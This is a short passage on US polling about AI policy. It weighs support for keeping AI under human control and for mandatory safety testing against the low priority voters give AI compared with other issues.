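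In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). People rated each goal separately, so the poll doesn't show how much of the US lead over China they would give up for more testing.

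The AI Policy Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation both campaign on AI policy. The institute recruited its respondents from online panels that people choose to join, and its margin of error doesn't account for how those people might differ from other voters. But Quinnipiac, a university pollster, also found strong support for safety standards, so the groups' advocacy alone doesn't explain the results.

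Most voters also care more about other issues. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the time of the June order. Although 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A member of Congress could therefore vote against compulsory testing, despite its popularity, without losing many votes over it.
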